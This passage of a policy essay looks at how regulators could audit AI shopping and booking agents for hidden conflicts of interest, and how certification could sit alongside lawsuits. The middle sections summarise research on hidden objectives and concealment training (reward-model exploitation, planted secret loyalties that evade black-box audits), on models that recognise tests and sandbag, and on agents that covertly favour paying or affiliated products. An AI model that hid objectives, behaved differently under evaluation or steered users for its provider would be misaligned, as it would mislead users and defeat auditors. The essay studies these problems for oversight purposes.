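A promise about advertisements is also narrower than a promise of loyalty. It may not cover commissions on purchases, for example, or the provider's agreements with publishers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit data, and that such deals affect which sources an assistant can use. Turning off advertisements would not remove that influence.

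The promise also may not cover advertising by other companies. Many AI agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other services. A shopping tool can return a paid listing to the agent, which may then recommend it without mentioning the payment. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on only 579 of them (0.57%). Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements they collected were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led.

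In these cases the agent's provider may earn nothing and have no conflict of interest, yet the user gets biased advice. A paired test that changed only the provider's own commissions would not detect this bias. The researchers propose that tools attach a standard label to every paid item, which the user's software could display regardless of what the agent wrote. An assessor could then check whether the agent's choices changed when the paid items were removed.

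### What behaviour cannot show

An auditor can run a paired test without deciding which hotel is best for the user. This makes the test practical, but an agent can pass it while serving its user badly. An agent that chose hotels at random would pass, and so would one that always booked the most expensive room, as long as commissions didn't affect its choices.

To go further, the auditor would have to know what the user wants, and a conversation may not reveal it. Li gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is much better in another respect, and their battery life is the same. The assistant asks two shoppers whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both answer "comfort", and the assistant recommends B. That is the right choice for one shopper, who cares most about comfort, but the other cares far more about the feature the assistant never mentioned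 and would have been better off with A. The two transcripts are identical, so an auditor could not tell from them which shopper had received good advice. Li could tell only because the simulation had fixed the shoppers' preferences in advance.

Behaviour is also weak evidence of where a preference came from. *The Quiet Bundling* reports a test of coding agents by Free Systems in which Claude chose software tools made by its developer, Anthropic, more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. There was no commission that an auditor could switch off. When the agents learned that the rival's product was better for the job, Codex mostly changed its choice, but Claude did not. The companies benefit from these preferences, but that does not prove they intended them. The models may have seen more examples of their own developers' tools in training.

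The same difficulty would arise with a hotel agent that had learned to prefer large chains from old bookings driven by commissions. The assessor could swap the names of a chain hotel and an independent one, leaving the prices, reviews and rooms unchanged. If the agent still favoured whichever hotel had the chain's name, the test would have exposed a preference that the commission switch missed. But the agent may have learned this preference from travellers who like chains because they know what to expect. To find out whether it had learned it from commissions instead, the assessor would need to see the training data and know which hotels were paying the provider when those bookings were made.

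## What can records and access to the model add, and who would do the auditing?

To find out why a hotel agent prefers large chains, an auditor needs evidence that only the provider and its business partners hold. This evidence is in ordinary business records and in the model itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that auditors with restricted access may be able to confirm what a company's policies are meant to do, but not whether they work.

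### What the provider's files can show

#### Commission contracts and revenue

Commission contracts are the easiest evidence to verify because the hotels have copies. An auditor can ask a sample of hotels what they pay, much as financial auditors ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe. If a hotel reports a payment that the provider never showed users, the provider has violated the requirement to disclose payments.

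Revenue figures for each recommendation give a rough check on whether payments influence advice. Suppose hotels that pay commission offer 40% of the rooms that meet users' criteria but receive 55% of the bookings. Those hotels may be better, so the gap would not prove steering, but the auditor could use it to decide where to run paired tests.

A provider could get around this check by replacing commissions with a flat marketing fee. If a hotel chain pays the provider $2 million a year and renews the deal only when bookings are high, the provider earns no commission on any booking but still gains by steering users to the chain. The auditor would have to read the renewal negotiations as well as the contract.

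#### Instructions and ranking weights

An auditor can also read the instructions the provider gives its agent and the formula it uses to rank hotels. Suppose the formula is:

score = *q* − price + *w* × commission

Here *q* is the dollar value of a hotel's advantages, and *w* is the weight the formula gives to each dollar the provider earns. If *w* is above zero, commissions influence the ranking, and the auditor can establish this without making any test bookings. The instructions might also reveal disobedience, for example by telling the agent to treat users' budgets as flexible.

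A weight of zero on commission proves much less. Suppose hotel A costs $180 and has advantages worth $20, while hotel B costs $150 and has none. A scores −160 and B scores −150, so B wins. The provider then adds a $15 bonus for "reliable partners", and only hotels that pay commission can become partners. A's score rises to −145 and A wins, although the word "commission" no longer appears in the formula. The auditor therefore has to check which hotels qualify for each bonus. Instructions that sound loyal are no more reassuring, given how GPT-5.1 responded to them in the flight-booking study.

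#### What training rewarded

Developers often train a model by scoring its answers, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An auditor who finds that the score rises with commissions or with time spent in the app has strong evidence that the developer built a conflict of interest into the agent. Examining how answers are scored can expose learned preferences that paired tests miss.

A harmless-looking reward, such as one for completed bookings, can have the same effect. If the hotels that pay commission also have faster booking systems, the agent will complete more bookings with them and learn to prefer them. An auditor could check for this by comparing the scores given in training to paying and non-paying hotels of similar price and quality. A travel agency that builds on another company's model will not have these records, so its auditor would also need access to the developer.

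#### Experiment logs and bonuses

Online companies often try two versions of a service on random groups of users and keep the one that performs better. This can produce a biased agent even if nobody trained it to favour anyone. Suppose the current version earns the provider $8.00 a booking, and users pay $160.00 on average. A new version earns $8.90, but users pay $161.30 for equally good rooms. A provider that sees these results and releases the new version knows that it gains 90 cents a booking while its users lose $1.30. The FTC would need this kind of evidence to collect civil penalties.

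Bonus plans show whether the conflict of interest extends to the people who make decisions. A written policy against favouritism offers little protection if the team that adjusts recommendations earns more when commission revenue rises.

A provider could keep damaging evidence out of its logs by recording revenue and never calculating what users might have saved. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, discusses this kind of deliberate ignorance, in which firms avoid research that might expose them to legal risk. A regulator could require providers to record users' costs alongside their own revenue in every experiment. Managers could also discuss their reasons only in person, as a Practice Fusion employee advised, and that would be harder to prevent.

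#### The model's internals

The model itself is the hardest evidence to interpret. Researchers can record its internal activity while it answers and use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split that activity into simpler features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. If a feature related to sponsorship were active whenever a hotel-booking agent chose a sponsor's hotel, the auditor would have reason to suspect that sponsorship influenced the choice. This would not be proof, because a model can represent the fact that a hotel is a sponsor without that fact affecting its choice.

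A provider could also open its model to inspection while keeping the bias in separate search software that decides which hotels the model sees.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. They trained the model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training. For example, it learned to put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong, because it had been taught that the scoring systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model requests and read its answers, did not.

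Only one team was in the restricted group, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to access. It also can't separate the value of the training data from that of the internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

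The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI system to write many varied passages for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some models but never did as well as the best tools that used only its outputs. The results also depended on whether the researchers had trained a model's behaviour into it with documents describing that behaviour or with example chats. After the stronger of two kinds of concealment training, the best tool still succeeded in 82.6% of attempts on the models trained on documents, but no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on those trained on chats.

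These results are consistent with the 2025 experiment, because the AI investigator did not have the training data. They suggest that an auditor who receives a copy of the model without the developer's training records may gain little. Even the successful conversational tools can require more access than a consumer has, since many services do not let customers bypass the chat format.

Some of the planted behaviours resemble disloyalty. The investigator reliably found models that promoted themselves or tried to make users emotionally attached, because they did so in ordinary conversations. It rarely succeeded through conversation alone with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. An agent that steered only wealthy travellers could be similarly hard to catch. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed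 the favouritism towards researchers in 29 of 32 attempts on the two models with the weaker concealment training.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside testing can miss a narrow planted loyalty, while checks of the training data can reveal it. Real commercial bias may be harder to find than these planted examples. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that when researchers add a behaviour through narrow training, it may leave clearer traces than one that emerges more gradually, such as a preference for hotel chains that a model might learn from millions of old bookings.

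### When a system recognises the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that could recognise an emissions test. Cars in a laboratory test follow a set pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

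Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI agent might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that models can already behave differently during evaluations. In their experiment, a testing team misjudged four of five models at its first attempt.

An agent may be able to tell that it is being tested, because a thousand nearly identical booking requests look nothing like a family's messages about a holiday. Auditors can make their tests less obvious by adapting requests from real conversations, but they also need an equivalent of the road test, to measure how the agent treats real customers. They can use the provider's contracts to find when each hotel began paying commission, then compare its real bookings with those of similar hotels that did not start paying. Suppose paired tests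 find that commissions shift bookings by one percentage point, but hotels that start paying gain eight points in real bookings relative to the others. Those hotels may have improved their rooms or cut their prices at the same time. If they did not, the auditor should suspect that the agent behaves differently under test.

### Audits that the law already requires

#### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how online services handle illegal content and other risks. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. An audit firm may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and it must stop auditing a company after ten consecutive years. It also may not sell the company related services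 in the year before or after the audit.

Large accounting and consulting firms carried out most of the first audits, which companies published in late 2024. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. Several services received negative overall opinions. One failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so readers can learn little from it about how well a company protects its users.

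The companies choose their own auditors. They also supply many of the benchmarks, because the Act uses broad terms without setting tests for them. A loyalty audit would have the same weakness if a provider could decide what counted as influence. The published results are also hard to use. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call this year's risk assessments and audits "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their publication built an AI research tool for searching them.

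ChatGPT will soon need such an audit. The European Commission designated it as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU at the time, more than three times the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. The first companies to have these duties became subject to them in August 2023, and their audits appeared about 15 months later. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028.

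Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that OpenAI must assess risks to consumer protection in online purchasing. They also report that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August, and that advertisements are most likely to accompany requests for product recommendations, appearing in 10% to 14% of sessions. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask whether OpenAI had examined how advertising affects ChatGPT's recommendations. But the audit would assess how OpenAI manages that risk, not whether ChatGPT puts each user's interests first. The audit also might not cover purchases that did not involve the search function.

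#### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer model for a loyalty audit because it requires a specific statistical test. Employers may use certain automated tools to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

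The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a very low ratio can still comply with the audit law, though it may face a discrimination claim.

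Few employers have published an audit report or notice. When 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance*, a few months after enforcement began, they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do so. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

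The city did not do much better at finding violations. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem. The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

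The audits have serious gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find and reported that many lacked demographic data or relied on unsuitable test data. Missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. If another 20 rejected applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the tool selected 42 of 120 women, or 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.70. A provider could similarly make its loyalty results look better by leaving out bookings made through an intermediary whose commissions it had not recorded.

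Most published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results had good reason not to publish. Some employers or auditors also replaced each old audit when they posted a new one, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save copies. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to examine a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

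Better drafting could prevent many of these problems. A loyalty law could cover every agent that recommends or buys things for users, so that providers could not decide for themselves whether it applied. It could also set a pass mark, require developers to cooperate with audits of services built on their models, and have the regulator keep a public register of results.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

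Under both laws, a company normally chooses and pays its own auditor, as PIP did with the notified body that certified its breast implants. An auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

The best evidence that it matters how auditors are hired and supervised comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on an experiment published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. Because the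 three changes were made together, the experiment does not show which mattered most. A loyalty regulator could adopt all three, collecting fees from providers and assigning auditors itself.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose milder safeguards for audits of the most advanced AI companies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving to or from an AI company. A separate body would supervise the auditors. The paper also calls for urgently exploring ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and so have a professional interest in the growth of auditing, but that interest does not explain why they would want auditors to be supervised.

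They grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest of four levels, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Their proposal concerns safety and security, and a loyalty audit would not need the highest level for everything. An auditor could confirm commission payments with hotels without advanced AI research, but ruling out a preference that a developer had deliberately hidden in its model would be far harder.

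A yearly audit is also too infrequent for software that changes every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days, and want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews, automated monitoring, and further reviews after major changes. For a hotel agent, the provider could run the paired tests before every update and send the results to the auditor. The auditor would examine contracts and experiment logs less often. It would also need to keep some test requests secret and replace them regularly, because otherwise the provider could adjust each new version until it passed the requests it already knew.

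### Which requirements an auditor could verify

The table applies this evidence to the parts of loyalty that a regulator might specify for an agent that buys or books things. "Verifiable now" means an outsider could test the requirement using the consumer service. "Verifiable with access" means the auditor would need the provider's cooperation or legal power to compel it. An auditor could still miss breaches in either category.

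| Requirement | Status | Evidence and remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within the user's explicit limits | Verifiable now | Repeated test bookings, though rare failures may escape |
| The agent shows the cheapest option that meets the user's criteria | Verifiable now | Comparison with options available elsewhere at the same time |
| The provider discloses every payment that depends on the user's choice | Verifiable with access | Contracts, accounts and confirmation from sellers; disguised payments may escape |
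| Current payments do not influence recommendations | Verifiable with access | Paired tests on a copy of the service, checked against real bookings |
| The provider uses data only for the user's task or a purpose the user approved | Verifiable with access | Data logs and staff permissions; someone must judge what the task needs |
| The provider keeps accurate records of the options the agent compared | Verifiable with access | Comparison of the records with the auditor's own test bookings |
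| The provider does not knowingly release versions that earn it more at users' expense | Verifiable with access | Experiment logs and bonus plans; unrecorded discussions may escape |
| The agent has no lasting bias from payments that influenced its training | Not verifiable | Training records can reveal a bias, but no current method can rule one out |
| The agent tells the user every fact that would matter to the decision | Not verifiable | What matters depends on the user, who may not have said |
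| In all other respects, the agent pursues the user's interests | Not verifiable | No test can cover situations that nobody has foreseen |

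## Should certification replace lawsuits or sit beside them?

No current audit can establish that an AI agent will pursue its user's interests in situations nobody has foreseen. A court can judge what the agent did in such a situation afterwards, but only if users can still sue. A law that requires certificates therefore has to settle whether a certificate ends a user's claim, makes it harder to win, or has no effect on it.

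### Shavell's four tests

Economists often use four tests from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School to choose between lawsuits and safety rules. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell asks who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually know more than regulators about their own products, which is an argument for lawsuits. A regulator has to decide in advance how careful a company should be, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm can decide using its own information. A provider knows its commission contracts, its experiments and how it trained its agent. But a travel agency that builds on another company's model may know less about the biases agents learn in training than a regulator that has tested fifty agents.

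Google's parent could afford to refund every overcharged traveller, but a start-up that overcharged a million people by $30 would owe $30 million and might go bankrupt. A provider can more easily afford to surrender its profits than to pay these refunds, because it has received the profits, although it may have spent them.

Hidden commissions are unlikely to lead to lawsuits, which is a strong reason to favour rules. Victims cannot trace the harm to its source, and the harm is spread across many people. Shavell gives health and environmental risks as examples of harm that escapes the courts for either of these reasons.

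Whether certification or lawsuits cost less to administer depends on how often the harm occurs. Shavell (2012) shows that negligence lawsuits have an inherent cost advantage, because a court examines a company's conduct only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator ordinarily checks it regardless. The savings are large when accidents are rare. But a biased hotel agent does harm every day, and one set of paired tests costs far less than thousands of separate claims. For rarer requests, such as help choosing between cancer treatments, waiting for a complaint may be cheaper.

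The tests therefore favour rules for frequent, small overcharges and lawsuits for rare decisions with high stakes. A legislator can also use both.

#### When it pays to have both

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out when the combination is worthwhile. A company spends *x* on precautions, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of causing a harm of size *h*. Society wants to minimise the total cost:

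*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

A company that faces only lawsuits minimises something smaller:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

A company spends too little on preventing harm if it might not be sued afterward, or if the harm would exceed its assets. Regulation avoids this problem, but a regulator that cannot tell risky companies from safe ones has to set the same standard for all of them.

Suppose a provider spending *x* thousand dollars on checks has a 1 in (1 + *x*) chance of releasing a biased agent. The bias would cost a small provider's users $100,000 and a large provider's users $10 million. The ideal spending is $9,000 for the small provider and $99,000 for the large one. With equal numbers of each, the best single standard is about $70,000, which is far too much for the small provider and too little for the large one.

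If victims sue 64% of the time and the large provider can pay, it will spend $79,000. The regulator can then lower the standard to $9,000, which suits the small provider. But if victims sue only 1% of the time, the threat of lawsuits would make the large provider spend just $9,000, so the standard has to stay at $70,000 and the lawsuits add nothing.

Hidden commissions are probably closer to the 1% case. Lawsuits would be more useful if the law required providers to keep payment records, gave users access to them and allowed collective claims.

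The model counts only harm, so it gives no reason to prevent a secret commission that does not harm the user, although fiduciary law would still take that commission away.

### When approval blocks a claim

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) also makes an economic case for letting approval limit lawsuits. It argues that courts make mistakes, and that the resulting uncertainty discourages companies from entering markets and innovating. It concludes that compliance with safety standards should bar lawsuits entirely in some situations and only reduce penalties in others. American courts have had to decide how far approval protects the makers of medical devices.

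In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a balloon catheter that had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during surgery. His doctor had inflated it past the limit on its label, which also warned against using it in arteries like his. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture. The FDA had given the catheter full approval, which takes an average of 1,200 hours of review. A federal statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that a state's ordinary negligence and product liability rules count as such requirements, so the Riegels' claims failed.

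In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result under the same statute and let a patient's claims go ahead. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed, and her doctor thought a faulty wire was the likely cause. The FDA had let Medtronic sell that model of wire because it was substantially equivalent to older devices, a review that took an average of 20 hours. The agency had told the company not to treat this clearance as an endorsement of the wire's safety.

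The important difference was that the FDA had weighed the catheter's risks against its benefits but had only compared the wire with older products. A loyalty law could likewise let a certificate block lawsuits only over matters the certifier had tested. A certificate based on paired tests of commissions, for example, would not block a lawsuit over a hotel chain's loan to the provider.

The majority in *Riegel* also argued that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients whom a riskier, more effective device has helped. This is a weaker reason to shield secret commissions from lawsuits. Making a catheter safer might make it less effective, but users would lose little if a provider had to reveal its commissions, except perhaps a free service the commissions paid for.

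Some lawsuits remain possible even after full approval. A state may still award damages when a manufacturer breaks the FDA's rules, because this "parallel" claim adds no new requirement. If a loyalty certificate prohibited undisclosed commissions, a similar statute would let users sue over a commission the provider had hidden. They might have less success if the provider had deceived the certifier by submitting a well-behaved copy of its agent. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court barred state claims that a company had obtained clearance by deceiving the FDA.

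#### The presumption in between

A rebuttable presumption, like the one in the AI AGENT Act draft, falls between these two outcomes. It would let the claim go ahead but require the user to show that a certified agent was disloyal.

For hidden commissions, the presumption could protect providers almost as much as a complete bar on lawsuits, because the user sees only a $180 charge, while the provider holds the hotel contract and the record of the $150 room it rejected. Legislators could reduce this problem by withdrawing the presumption from any provider that failed to hand over those records. A public authority with the power to demand them could rebut the presumption more easily than a user could.

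### Why product liability does not cover the overcharge

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, usually without proof that they were careless. It appears to offer users a way to sue over a disloyal AI agent without proving a fiduciary relationship.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly covers software and AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats their developers as manufacturers. It also covers software that people get in exchange for personal data, unless the provider uses the data only for purposes such as security. The rules apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

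But the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Neither purely financial loss nor a breach of privacy creates liability by itself. A traveller who paid $30 too much therefore has no claim under it, however clearly the agent favoured its provider. The directive leaves other grounds for compensation intact, so the traveller could still rely on national contract or consumer law.

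The directive could cover a disloyal system that caused an injury. If a companion app manipulated a depressed user into staying subscribed and made the depression worse, the user might have a claim. The provider could answer that the harm came from what the chatbot said, and that the directive excludes information.

American courts have begun to make a similar distinction. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies to proceed. A 14-year-old boy had used the company's chatbots for months before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning. Another family brought product liability claims against OpenAI in California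 in August 2025.

These cases concern deaths, so they do little for someone who has lost money. American courts also generally reject product liability claims for purely financial loss.

*The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay by the law firm ZwillGen, points out that a product can be safe and work as intended while sacrificing the user's interests to its maker's profit. It suggests that legislators could widen the meaning of "defect" to include design choices that foreseeably produce disloyal outcomes. In Europe, legislators would also have to change the list of recoverable losses, which does not include an overcharge caused by a defect.

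### What each remedy does to the provider

In the paired-test example, the commission shifted 40,000 of a million bookings to hotel A, which cost users $1.2 million and earned the provider an extra $864,000. The provider's secret commissions totaled $4.32 million, because it also collected them on 160,000 bookings that the hotel would have received anyway. We assume that an honest provider could have disclosed the commission and kept its earnings from those 160,000.

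The remedy determines how likely a successful claim must be to deter the provider:

| What a court orders | Steering still pays if the chance of a successful claim is below |
|---|---|
| Surrender of the extra $864,000 | 100% |
| Compensation for users' losses of $1.2 million | 72% |
| Surrender of all $4.32 million in secret commissions | 20% |

The fiduciary remedy is the strongest of the three because it also takes commissions on bookings that the agent would have made anyway. The claim is also simpler to prove, because nobody has to work out which users the agent steered. But if the chance of a successful claim is 1%, even this remedy will not deter a provider that cares only about money.

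A regulator can make up for a low chance of detection with a larger fine. If the chance is 1%, the fine would have to exceed $86.4 million. The maximum under Warner's draft would be about $2.1 billion for the 40,000 additional bookings at hotel A if each involved a different user. But a fine normally goes to the government. Boine takes the fiduciary view that if a digital therapist's provider profits by exploiting a patient, for example by having the therapist recommend the provider's own paid meditation app, it should give the profit to the patient and disclose the conflict.

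Recall and removal from a register are better than lawsuits at stopping future harm. A court that orders a provider to surrender last year's commissions may leave the same agent booking hotels, whereas a regulator can require a corrected version. But removing the agent from the market does not repay users for past losses.

These remedies can work together. In her *Riegel* dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted that the FDA can order a manufacturer to repair a device, replace it or refund its price. Under the statute, obeying such an order does not free the manufacturer from liability, but courts subtract the value of the FDA's remedy from any damages for financial loss. Under a loyalty law, courts could similarly subtract refunds from the damages a provider owes its users.

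### Paperwork as proof

Even a law that allowed lawsuits could fail if judges accepted certificates too readily. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to workplace discrimination laws. The laws did not define compliance precisely, so employers wrote policies, created complaints procedures and trained their staff. In a 2011 study of a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted these measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked.

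The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in data protection. His *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) describes companies that reduce privacy duties to assessments, records and software bought from compliance vendors, then present these as proof that they obey the law. An AI provider could do the same with a conflict-of-interest policy and a certificate. ZwillGen also warns that product law could reduce a relationship of trust to a "compliance checklist".

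A good reply is that precise rules also help people who sue. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, a product that violates a safety rule is defective as to the risks the rule addresses, though a product that follows the rule may still be defective. The EU directive likewise requires courts to presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question.

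If a loyalty rule required records of rejected options and payments, a user's lawyer could use them to show that the agent had found hotel B at $150 and that hotel A had paid $21.60. Without the rule, the judge might have to infer the agent's reasons from a system that nobody can fully explain.

Whether certification rules help users or shield providers depends largely on what they require. A company can easily write a policy against favouritism, but it would find it much harder to fake good results if an independent assessor tested how much commissions affect recommendations in the version the public uses. Judges would still need to check what the certificate covered, because a provider could pass that test and hide a different conflict of interest.

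### Three ways to combine them

The hotel example can show how certification and lawsuits might fit together. In the overcharge case, the agent books hotel A at $180 for a hidden commission. In the no-loss case, both hotels cost $150, but one pays a hidden commission. In the loan case, the law bans commissions, so a hotel chain gives the provider a cheap loan and the agent favours the chain's hotels.

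| Design | Overcharge | No loss | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules as a minimum, with a duty of loyalty on top | The provider breaks a rule, and the user can claim the commission | The same | The provider obeys the rules but breaches the duty |
| Certification as a presumption of loyalty | The user must overcome the presumption | The same, and the law must prohibit secret profits that cause no loss | The provider is protected unless the presumption covers only what the certifier tested |
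| Fiduciary status for certain functions | The user can claim the commission | The same | The user can claim the provider's profit from the loan |

#### Rules with a duty on top

Under this design, every agent needs a certificate, but the certificate does not block any claim. Of the three designs, only this one both checks agents before sale and keeps the duty at full strength to cover the loan. The drawback is uncertainty, because a provider could pass every test and still lose in court over a benefit it did not know was forbidden. Legislators could reduce that uncertainty by letting providers ask the regulator in advance whether an arrangement is acceptable.

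#### A presumption of loyalty

A presumption gives honest providers more security, but it works poorly in disputes over individual bookings. A certificate based on paired tests describes an agent's average behaviour. If the regulator allows commissions to shift bookings by up to 2 percentage points, a certified agent could steer 20,000 of a million bookings, costing users $600,000. The certificate would be accurate, but it would be poor evidence about any one of those bookings. A presumption makes more sense when a regulator challenges the agent's overall behaviour than when a traveller challenges a single charge.

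#### Fiduciary status by function

American pension law offers a model for the third design. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), companies that serve a pension plan become fiduciaries to the extent that they have discretion over its assets or give it investment advice for a fee. ZwillGen notes that this can apply to a company with no one-to-one relationship with the plan's members. The same company may do other work for the plan, such as printing forms, without owing a duty of loyalty for that work.

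A similar law could make a provider a fiduciary when its agent chooses what to buy for someone, but not when it drafts a poem. This would avoid the difficulty in *Hopcraft*, where the customer had to show that the car dealer had undertaken to act for him. Providers might respond by making users press "confirm", so that the user technically made the final choice. To address this, the law could follow ERISA's rule on advice, which covers recommendations as well as decisions and counts indirect payment as a fee.

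ZwillGen argues that the developer of an AI system with power over money could be a fiduciary on this basis. That seems right if the developer also runs the service. The argument is less certain for a developer that only supplies a model to a travel agency, since the agency may decide how the system uses its discretion.

Pension law also combines an open-ended duty with specific bans. For instance, a fiduciary may not take a personal payment from someone doing business with the plan. Some other prohibited transactions have exemptions, but in *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025) the Supreme Court held that the defendant must prove an exemption applies. A presumption of loyalty would instead put the burden of proof on the user.

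But ERISA does not test products before sale, so fiduciary status alone would leave most small overcharges undetected. Fiduciary status would work better if certification were also mandatory. Certification could still give providers some of the security that Schwartzstein and Shleifer want. If an agent later proved biased, a provider that had passed its tests and reported its payments honestly might face a smaller fine, but users would keep their claim to any commission the provider had hidden from them.
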